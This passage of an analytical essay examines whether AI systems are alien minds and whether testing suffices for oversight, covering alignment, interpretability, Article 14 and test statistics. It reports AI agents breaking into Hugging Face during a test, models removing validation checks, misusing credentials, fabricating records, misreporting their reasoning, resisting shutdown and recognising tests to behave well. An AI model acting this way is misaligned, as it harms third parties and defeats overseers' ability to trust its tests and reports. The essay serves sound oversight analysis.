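He then argues that this kind of intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence. A system that surpasses people at enough things can be very useful or very dangerous, even if it does not match them at everything. Current algorithms also tend to improve easily measured abilities faster than others. As AI overtakes people in more areas, it gets harder to tell exactly how capable it is.

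Pachocki's main inference is that, because machine intelligence comes from a different process, "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default", or that it would extend those principles to new cases as a person would. He divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it has been given. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar or hostile. He worries more about value alignment in the long term, because smarter systems will work with more abstract ideas, in settings less and less like their training and alongside other AI systems. They will need to keep to human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

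He describes two ways of training for this, and a weakness in each. In the first, developers reward a model for actions that score well against a set of written principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well in the average case, but it depends on which situations the training happened to cover. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere in training.

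The second method steers a model towards the well-behaved characters in the human text it first learned from. Its weakness is that later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to make good-sounding thoughts serve whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

Pachocki also says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training generalises, and one is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers must therefore check their results by experiment, and OpenAI's main check, reading the model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. He expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. He still sees a case for training smarter models quickly, mainly to defend against other AI, but wants development to slow where confidence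 in safety is lacking.

He is right that "we cannot assume" AI systems share our values, because their different origin removes a reason for confidence. But that does not establish that any system has alien values. In his own example, an agent won't deceive a person but will break into a company's computers, which suggests that it is applying a recognisable rule too narrowly, as many people do. He also reports that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a company's judgement of its own product, but if it is right, developers can improve a model's conduct even though its origin remains as unlike ours.

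### How a language model adds two numbers

The best-known evidence of alien computation comes from simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59, and traced which internal features contributed to the answer. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum. The other worked out only the last digit, using a stored association that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

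Together the two routes determine the answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means the sum is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

This is good evidence that the computation differs from the schoolbook method, but weaker evidence that it differs from what people do. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may also estimate the total and remember that 6 and 9 make 15. The model's false account of its method isn't especially alien either, since people also misreport their own reasoning. The model had presumably learned from human text how people explain addition, and it gave that explanation.

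The experiment matters more to the question of whether AI systems are inscrutable. A user who asked the model how it added the numbers would have received the correct sum with a clear, plausible but wrong explanation. The sum would not have revealed that the explanation was wrong, and a child who knows addition could still have predicted the answer of 95.

### Concepts without human words

Alien concepts would be a more serious obstacle to explanation, because a perfect translation of a network's numbers into human terms might not exist. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this is possible in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. "Content" is what an output means, and "metasemantics" is whatever makes it mean that. In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime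 reports and traffic logs into an AI system, which identifies a crucial factor and points to several instances of it: some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known parasite, or it might be a real cause that fits no human category, in which case people would struggle even to say what kind of thing they were looking for.

An AI system could use familiar words and still have an alien mind. If a credit-scoring system outputs "Lucie is high risk", the words alone don't show that the output means what a bank clerk would mean by it. The sentence could express a category that only the system uses.

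Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to cope with an AI's unfamiliar concepts. In "bridging", people look for a concept of their own that does a similar job, even if it doesn't match exactly. Cappelen and Dever compare this to replacing "ouch", which expresses pain without describing it, with "I am in pain", which means something different but is good enough for most purposes. In "integration", people learn the new category and name it. Both are easier when people at least know what kind of output the AI produces, such as a label that sorts objects into groups. They are much harder when an AI draws maps by its own rules, using symbols that have meaning only in combination.

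The argument so far is about what could happen, and the authors call much of it exploratory. They conclude that the AI systems they know are "fundamentally different, but not alien", because people built them to do familiar things, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones. The possibility of alien AI still matters for oversight. A rule such as "do not injure a human being" works as intended only if the system has a concept of injury, or one close enough. Similarly, a right to an explanation, of the sort European data protection law provides, is hard to honour if the real reason for a decision is a category that nobody can put into words.

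### Human text and converging representations

The main evidence against alien concepts is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith points out that a model must therefore learn early in its development what people mean by "honesty" or "harmlessness". Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made humans desire genetic fitness directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. A model may have a perfect concept of honesty without being motivated to be honest, but training can more easily build a motive from a concept the model already has.

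Experiments give some support to this. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues used an odd-one-out task, in which a model is given three objects and picks the one that fits least well. From 4.7 million choices covering 1,854 objects, they worked out 66 dimensions along which the models appeared to compare things. Many were easy to interpret, and their overall organisation resembled the one other researchers had found in people. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Florian Mahner and colleagues found that image networks shared some dimensions with people, but relied much more on how things look and less on what they are than people do.

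Different AI models may also be growing more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested whether models trained on images and models trained on text represent the same items as similar. Better language models matched the image models more closely. The authors suggest that all these networks are approaching a shared model of the world that produced their data. But the highest score between language and vision models was only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and the authors leave open whether that is a strong match obscured by noise or a poor match.

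None of these studies shows that models share human motives, and two systems can group objects alike while using those groupings for opposite ends. The studies also compare everyday things such as animals and tools, whose real similarities encourage similar groupings, so they provide little evidence about concepts such as "harm" or "permission". Still, they make it unlikely that today's models have mostly untranslatable concepts. Emergent misalignment is further evidence of this. Models trained on code with undisclosed security flaws went on to behave like villains, a human category that people could recognise quickly once the behaviour appeared, even if few would have predicted it from the code.

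This evidence may weaken as training changes. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and the methods that get results need not resemble anything people have written down. Pachocki has this worry about training on very hard objectives.

### Objections to calling AI a mind at all

Some critics object less to "alien" than to "mind". *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to view large models primarily as intelligent agents. It compares them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, and a language model condenses a vast body of text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier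 applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The paper suggests that people mistake such systems for agents because stories have always used invented characters to pass on information.

This account is convincing about where a model's abilities come from, but less so about what models do now. Farrell and colleagues described agents as able to perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and design new goals, and judged AI systems to be very far from these capacities. Eighteen months later, Pachocki described models that operate computers, collaborate with one another and carry out research projects. It is debatable whether such a model ever designs a truly new goal, but an agent that breaks into a company's servers does more than a library catalogue does, regardless of where it learned how.

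Calling AI a social technology does not make it easier to understand either. Farrell and colleagues note that buyers and producers do not have to understand an economy, because they can get the information they need from the price. In their example of how this can fail, central banks before 2008 reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability built up until it caused a global crisis. The central banks missed this instability even though people had made every part of the system.

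Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, makes a more practical objection, telling UnHerd that treating AI as an alien intelligence "reduces our choices and has a way of paralysing us". He would rather describe it as a social collaboration, "a giant mash-up of human expression". If a chatbot says something disturbing, the useful explanation would be that it was imitating a soap opera or fan fiction. Developers could trace valuable outputs to the people whose work contributed most, and pay them. Lanier did not sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, because he thought it treated the technology as an alien entity. He asks how anyone could regulate such an entity or define the harm it does.

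Tracing outputs to human sources is a worthwhile aim, but Lanier's claim that these programs contain no representation of ideas is hard to reconcile with the features researchers have since found. *An Alien Mind* proposes outside auditors and mandatory safety standards, which are ordinary regulatory tools, so the alien framing has not paralysed everyone who uses it.

In the UnHerd interview, Lanier compares AI with the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-correction software contributed to two fatal crashes. He blames the way Boeing sold the aircraft, trained pilots and withheld information more than the software's basic function. That is a good reason to look at institutions as well as code, but it also suggests that operators need some understanding of even a machine that isn't alien at all.

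The Italian technology site Key4biz suspects a commercial motive. Its article *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* says that the title *An Alien Mind* is not a neutral choice of words. It argues that the essay presents growth in computing power almost as a law of nature, which draws attention away from who decided to accelerate, who pays for it and who controls the infrastructure. OpenAI warns against a race that it is helping to lead. That is a reasonable criticism, but the essay does not treat the path as fixed. In it, Pachocki calls for a conscious choice about how to proceed and says that greatly speeding up the research is not the right collective decision. Even if his motives were commercial, his claims about how training generalises could still be true.

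In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, whose effects were enormous but took decades to spread. They expect businesses to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, which leaves time for familiar controls such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. Because this is largely a prediction about institutions, it is compatible with alien computation or even alien concepts, but it conflicts with the premise that the chance to intervene is closing. A defender of that premise could reply that the agents broke into Hugging Face during a developer's own test, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented the break-in.

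### What an analogy can support

The trouble with calling AI systems "alien" may be that it uses an analogy in place of an argument. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, accepts that analogies can help explain an idea. He objects that people treat them as evidence, and that they give the impression of a specific, credible model of AI where none exists. The word "alien" suggests creatures that share no history or culture with us, and perhaps an invasion. Language models learned from our culture, so at least part of that picture is wrong.

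People who call AI systems "alien" can reply that they use the word to admit ignorance. Nobody has met an alien, and a friendly one is as easy to imagine as a hostile one, so the comparison is unlikely to make anyone overconfident. A comparison with today's chatbots could be more misleading, because it encourages people to assume that future systems will behave as well as present ones.

The reply works for Pachocki, who says only that people cannot assume good behaviour, but less well for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are confident of disaster. They could answer that most possible goals are incompatible with human survival, so not knowing a system's goal is alarming. But training doesn't pick goals at random. The danger depends on which goals it tends to produce, and comparing AI systems to aliens provides no evidence about that.

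A shorter text, *against most ai risk analogies*, makes the same case and quotes a more useful kind of comparison. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explains that Google Maps is a poor analogy for modern AI because people decided what Google Maps should look like and wrote the code, and nobody produces AI systems that way. Her comparison points to one difference that anyone can check, and readers can follow it without picturing a creature.

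### Whether alien motives lead to catastrophe

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, is unsure whether AI motives are alien, and complains that pessimists use the evidence selectively. They cite Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in 2023 for threatening users, as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count the absence of more such incidents as evidence that it is easy. He finds that models that have deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for reasons a person can understand, such as finishing a task or protecting a value they had been taught. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal, but warned that this could change quickly.

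On this point, the later Hugging Face break-in fits what he had seen before. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. Students who try to get hold of a marking scheme have a similar motive. The attack was still dangerous, so human-like motives are less reassuring than one might hope.

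Carlsmith still finds it plausible that a full understanding of current models would reveal strange motives, and some of their written reasoning gives him a creepy impression of an alien mind. He therefore asks what would follow if they did have alien motives. Let h(x) be what a well-intentioned person would do in situation x, and f(x) what the AI does. Alien motives imply that

f(x) ≠ h(x) for some x

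For the inequality to lead to catastrophe, situation x must arise, the AI must have a dangerous option in it, and the AI must take that option. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares establish the inequality but do too little to show that these other conditions would be met.

He illustrates the gap with an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such an AI might still be safe if the two concepts never differ in situations where lying would give it power. Similarly, the self-driving car might never injure anyone if its concept of a pedestrian leaves out people dressed as trees, but it eventually will if the concept leaves out people lying in the road. Both concepts are alien, so knowing that a car's concept is alien does not tell an engineer whether the car is safe.

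The argument about ambition has the same gap. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with many drives to have at least one that is never satisfied, so the AI could always use a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to seize power, but perhaps not enough. An AI might also be averse to the methods involved or to the consequences of failing. A small ambition would lead it to seize power only if doing so had almost no downside for the AI, and people can make a takeover harder and riskier by restricting what the system can do.

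He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown. He would not try to build an AI whose idea of a perfect world is safe to maximise, because small errors might become disastrous. Refusing certain actions is more like sorting photographs into cats and non-cats than like designing the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but many are still reliable enough to use.

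Yudkowsky and Soares have a serious reply, much of which Carlsmith sets out himself. People will want AI systems that pursue long-term results, such as making a company money over ten years, and any rule against dangerous methods will get in the way. A capable system may find a method that its rules do not quite forbid. The goal will override a rule that is too weak, while a rule that is too strong may make the system useless. The motivated reasoning described in *An Alien Mind* looks like an early example of a goal weakening a restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the situation that matters most is the first in which a takeover could succeed, so it will be unlike any in which developers could safely test a system.

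Carlsmith does not claim to have solved these problems. He says that relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous". He also says that alien motives make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new situations. But this difficulty is a matter of degree, and researchers can study it by training systems on one range of situations and testing them on another. This works only if the systems are not deliberately behaving well for the test.

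### The main argument without aliens

Even if AI is an unusually complicated product of human culture rather than something alien, the premise that AI systems are inscrutable is unaffected, because it depends on how training works. The CoinRun agent's running past its coin, for example, doesn't depend on whether we think of the agent as an alien mind.

The premises about losing the ability to intervene also don't depend on AI systems being alien minds. Institutions could hand over decisions too quickly and come to depend on systems they cannot switch off, even if those systems had ordinary motives. A system with alien motives might make the loss permanent by resisting correction, but so might one with the very human wish to finish its task.

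If AI systems are not alien minds, the premise that oversight requires understanding is weaker, because it relies on Bailey's contrast between a familiar driver and an alien car. Defenders of the premise would need another reason why a system's past behaviour is a poor guide to its future behaviour. If there is none, regulators could license a self-driving car much as they license a driver, with a test and a record of its accidents.

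## Whether tests of inputs and outputs are enough for oversight

If a driving test and an accident record are enough to license a self-driving car, the premise that oversight requires understanding is false as stated. Five years before Bailey's essay, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll defended a similar position in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), arguing that people can always understand a software system at the level that matters for governing it. Kroll thinks critics who call a system inscrutable focus too much on its mechanism and too little on the people who built it and its effects.

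### Understanding by design and by outcome

Kroll borrows two terms from logic, where an intensional definition of a set gives a rule for what belongs in it and an extensional definition lists its members. Intensional understanding of a system means knowing what its designers wanted it to do, how they built it to do that, and why they chose that way over the alternatives. For the car, this would include why the maker relied on cameras and what stopping distance it thought acceptable. Extensional understanding comes from measuring what goes in, what comes out and what happens as a result. For the car, this would include how often it brakes late, on which roads and for whom.

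One of Kroll's examples is COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail decisions. Journalists at ProPublica audited its results and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll adds that the disparity follows mathematically from different arrest rates together with a design requirement that scores correspond to risk equally well for everyone.

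Suppose, for example, that in each of two groups a score flags 60% of the people whom police later rearrest, and that police later rearrest 60% of the people it flags. If police rearrest 500 of the 1,000 people in the first group, the score correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200, or 40% of the 500 who are not rearrested. If police rearrest 300 of the 1,000 people in the second group, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120, or 17% of the 700 who are not rearrested. Auditors can find this disparity and explain it from the design requirement without looking at the formula that produces the score.

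Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of machine learning are generally hard to understand. But he says that when companies apply it to data without asking what the results should capture, inscrutability is their choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and they could overcome it with careful experiments or new data. Aviation systems are also complex, yet they come with robust guarantees of safety. He does not demand perfect foresight. Society punishes doctors who fall below the standard of care, even though they cannot foresee every outcome, and Kroll calls applying inadequate technology "malpractice". By that standard, a maker that released its car without validating it on real streets would be at fault whether or not anyone could have explained the network.

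A recent case supports Kroll's view. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, recounts how the US health insurer UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about an algorithm called nH Predict. In March 2026 a federal court ordered it to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and details of how its internal AI review board worked. The company already had this material, which contains the records of human decisions that Kroll wants overseers to examine.

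Publishing a system's code may achieve less than testing its inputs and outputs. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, adapted from remarks by the researcher danah boyd, cites Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered widely used web software in 2011. Anyone could read the code, and hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on it, but nobody identified the flaw until 2014.

### What is different about general-purpose models

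Much of Kroll's argument depends on software having a definite job. He imagines a lender whose model has learned that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. The correlation may be real, but clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers can change them, so Kroll thinks critical reviewers should reject the model. They can do this because they know what the model is for and can see that clothing is one of its inputs. If the lender gave a language model a video interview and asked for a recommendation, clothing would be somewhere among millions of pixels. The reviewers could still test for its effect by showing the model the same applicant in different clothes, but they would have to think of clothing first.

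Design records are also less informative when a system's learned aim can differ from its specified purpose. Records for the CoinRun agent would have correctly listed coins as its only reward, and it took an experiment to show that the agent had learned a different aim. Kroll calls for experiments as well as records, so this doesn't refute his method, but it means the method must rely mostly on its extensional half, the experiments.

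Kroll's standard of validation is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because users keep inventing new purposes and the developer can't show that the model is fit for all of them. Read strictly, his view might make every general release malpractice. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes authorising particular uses and leaving the model in general unlicensed. The same model might be acceptable for drafting routine letters but prohibited for autonomous diagnosis. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly, a difference that a single score for the model would have hidden.

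Konrad and colleagues want each use to meet six conditions: a defined domain, outputs that someone can check, monitoring after release, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each condition i gets a score vᵢ of 1 if the deployer has met and documented it and 0 otherwise, and the overall result is the lowest score:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

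Under this scheme, a hospital that has tested its diagnostic model very well but has no plan for withdrawing it scores zero and is not allowed to use the model. Interpretability research counts as evidence but is not required. Konrad and colleagues think it is unnecessary where people can check outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody monitors the system.

The scheme works better for a model that answers questions or reads scans than for an agent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had a narrow assignment and went beyond it. A licence restricted to that assignment would not have stopped them, because it would only have described what they were supposed to do.

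### How much outsiders can check

Extensional understanding requires access to the system or its results, and few people outside the developers have that access to the most capable models. *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article by Holz in Science, gives the example of research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for disclosing these incidents themselves, but says that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify them.

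Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were the source, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*. Hugging Face's defenders needed no knowledge of the model to detect the intrusion, which supports monitoring outcomes. But they could not establish from outside that the intruder was a model under test, or why it had attacked.

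Often only the developer can properly test an AI system, and even official testers have limited access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, with six hours of expert effort, found a universal jailbreak, a method that lets users get past a model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have addressed the problem before release, but that the institute could not properly test the final version. These limits on access are opacity of the kind Kroll describes, which comes from who controls a system, and a law could reduce them without any advance in interpretability.

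### Medicines and human experts

Defenders of opaque AI often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Clinical trials justified such treatments even though theory could not. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely, until a series of trials showed that this was false.

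The comparison is a good argument against requiring a full explanation, but it also shows how specific the evidence has to be. In one study, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was right because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have killed people. The network could pass every test on past records and still be unfit for that decision. The researchers noticed the danger because they could see how a more readable model factored in asthma.

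A trial of the admission decision itself, like those regulators require for drugs, might also have caught the error. But AI products rarely get the scrutiny that makes people trust drugs. Konrad and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a prospective study of how the device performed after release. Developers may also update a model every few weeks, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. And a model, unlike a drug, may be able to detect that it is being tested.

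The other common comparison is with people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may decide largely by how much she likes an applicant in the first few seconds, then give a respectable reason without knowing that it is false. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to demanding an account of the system's internals when a judge or a doctor has to provide only a reason that an ordinary person can use.

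Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think the double standard may arise because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (described in Young, 2022). This mistaken belief may also be why Bailey finds a human driver's account of a crash so reassuring.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues in premises so that he can attack it:

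1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore that concern is mistaken.

The second premise looks weaker than the first. If both loan officers and algorithms are opaque, perhaps both should be more transparent, and only the algorithm's design is still open to change. A loan officer with an odd prejudice also affects only the people who come to her desk, while a model with the same prejudice can affect every applicant at every bank that uses it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in certain situations.

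Konrad and colleagues make better use of the comparison with humans. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without understanding how her brain works because institutions provide other safeguards. She has passed examinations and practised under supervision, someone monitors her results, patients can sue her, and a board can take away her licence. Most of these arrangements could apply to AI. But the threat of losing a licence restrains a surgeon partly because she cares about keeping it, whereas with a model that pressure falls on the company.

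### Blame and compensation

How much people must know about an AI system to hold someone accountable for it depends on the kind of accountability. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, separates the question of who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from the question of who must pay compensation. It argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not answer the other.

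A court can make the self-driving car's manufacturer pay damages without finding out why the car hit the child, but blame depends on what people at the company knew and did. If its engineers had seen the car fail to detect small children in tests and released it anyway, their emails may be stronger evidence of blame than anything in the network. But if thorough tests didn't reveal the fault, the court may need to know whether a competent engineer could have found it to judge whether the company was careless, and that depends partly on the network.

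Opacity often makes claims hard to prove in court. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, and that model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. An injured person may be unable to show which of them made the mistake. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes the usual legal remedy, a rebuttable presumption of defect. When a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the court assumes that the system was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The burden of proof then falls on the party best able to make the system less opaque.

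When the cause of a harm is even less clear, a common fund can pay, so compensation can work with very little understanding of it. A tax on each dose funds the US program for vaccine injuries, and about 60% of the program's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

### What Article 14 asks overseers to understand

The European Union has written a requirement of understanding into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

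- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

A bank employee who oversees a credit-scoring system would need to know, for example, that it is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country, but not how its parameters represent income. The article mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account where available. Like the Pentagon's directive on weapons, it calls for knowledge of what a system can and cannot reliably do, which testing can largely provide.

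When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force a few days earlier postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies. The Legal 500's *The EU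 AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. An unchanged credit-scoring system from 2026 could therefore run for years without meeting Article 14.

### Whether explanations help human reviewers

Article 14 treats interpretation tools as a help to overseers and automation bias as a danger, but the tools can add to the bias. Kroll points out that a system can explain its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and that a plausible explanation of a wrong answer is especially persuasive to people who already tend to believe machines. He would judge an explanation by whether it helps the person and machine together perform better on a particular task.

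A study of whether explanations help oversight needs to measure how often people accept a system's correct outputs and how often they accept its wrong ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 95% of its correct readings and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 99% of the correct readings and 80% of the wrong ones. The explanations save her from rejecting 36 correct readings, but let through 30 more errors. She may well feel that she understands the system better, and her correct decisions rise from 905 to 911. But if a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second look, the explanations have made her a worse overseer. Good explanations would raise her acceptance of correct readings more than her acceptance of wrong ones, or ideally make her accept fewer wrong ones.

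The evidence is mixed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations produced afterwards can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, even when they only approximate what the system did. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, are more sceptical, and note the criticism that such methods merely rationalise a decision already made. Konrad and colleagues cite a study of difficult question-answering and programming tasks in which training a model on human feedback made its wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them. Such training rewards whatever human judges approve of, which can include answers that are persuasive but wrong.

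Some philosophers would want explanations even if they did not improve accuracy. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that people should avoid uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check outputs. On this view, opaque systems can still support high-risk decisions if a person makes the decision and can explain it. For instance, a judge could use a risk score to decide which files to read closely, then base her ruling on the files. This would give defendants real reasons, but she could decide cases only as fast as she could read the files.

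### What a clean test record proves

Kroll's approach needs tests that are informative about real use, and simple probability limits how informative they can be. Let p be the chance that a system fails on a typical use. If testers try n independent cases drawn from the same mix as real use, the chance of seeing no failures is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that the system passes all of them. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians conventionally set the probability to 5% and solve for p, which gives approximately

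p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 uses. At that rate, a service used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure.

Whether 300 failures a day is tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. A recipe chatbot could stay in use despite a few hundred bad recommendations a day, but a single failure might be too many for an agent with access to a power grid. Testing alone is therefore a strong basis for overseeing systems whose mistakes are small and reversible, but a weak one when a single mistake could be a disaster.

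Rare triggers are a particular problem. Suppose that the self-driving car always fails to see a child under one combination of light, clothing and background, which occurs in one scene in a million. The chance that 10,000 random tests include it even once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. With a million scenes a day, the car would meet the combination about once a day on average. Someone who discovered the trigger and wanted to cause harm could make it happen much more often.

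Testers can improve these odds by searching for failures instead of sampling at random. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to look for failures in its models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in the way, and fabricated records without telling the user. A search like this can find a trigger that random tests would almost certainly miss. But when it finds nothing, there is no formula for how much that proves, because it depends on how good the search was.

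### Models that recognise tests

The arithmetic so far assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break this assumption. Suppose that a model would misbehave in 0.1% of real uses, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Without recognition, 10,000 tests would produce ten failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. With it, only 1,000 tests measure anything. The expected number of failures falls to one, and the chance of seeing none rises to

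(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the model has a 37% chance of a spotless record. The bound from a clean result weakens in proportion:

| Share of 10,000 tests recognised | Tests that still count | 95% upper bound after no failures | Possible failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |

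The table rests on the optimistic assumption that a model is equally likely to recognise each test as a test. Scenarios that tempt a model to do something terrible tend to look contrived, so it might recognise exactly those in which it would otherwise misbehave. Even a low rate of recognition could then make the tests worthless.

Models have been able to recognise tests for some time. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no ability to recognise tests to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

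Anthropic's reviewers use interpretability tools to examine transcripts of safety audits, and another model scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. If recognition were evenly spread and always improved behaviour, 10,000 clean tests would still provide as much evidence as 5,700 that the model did not recognise, which is a tolerable loss. But cheema complains that Anthropic's published account gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

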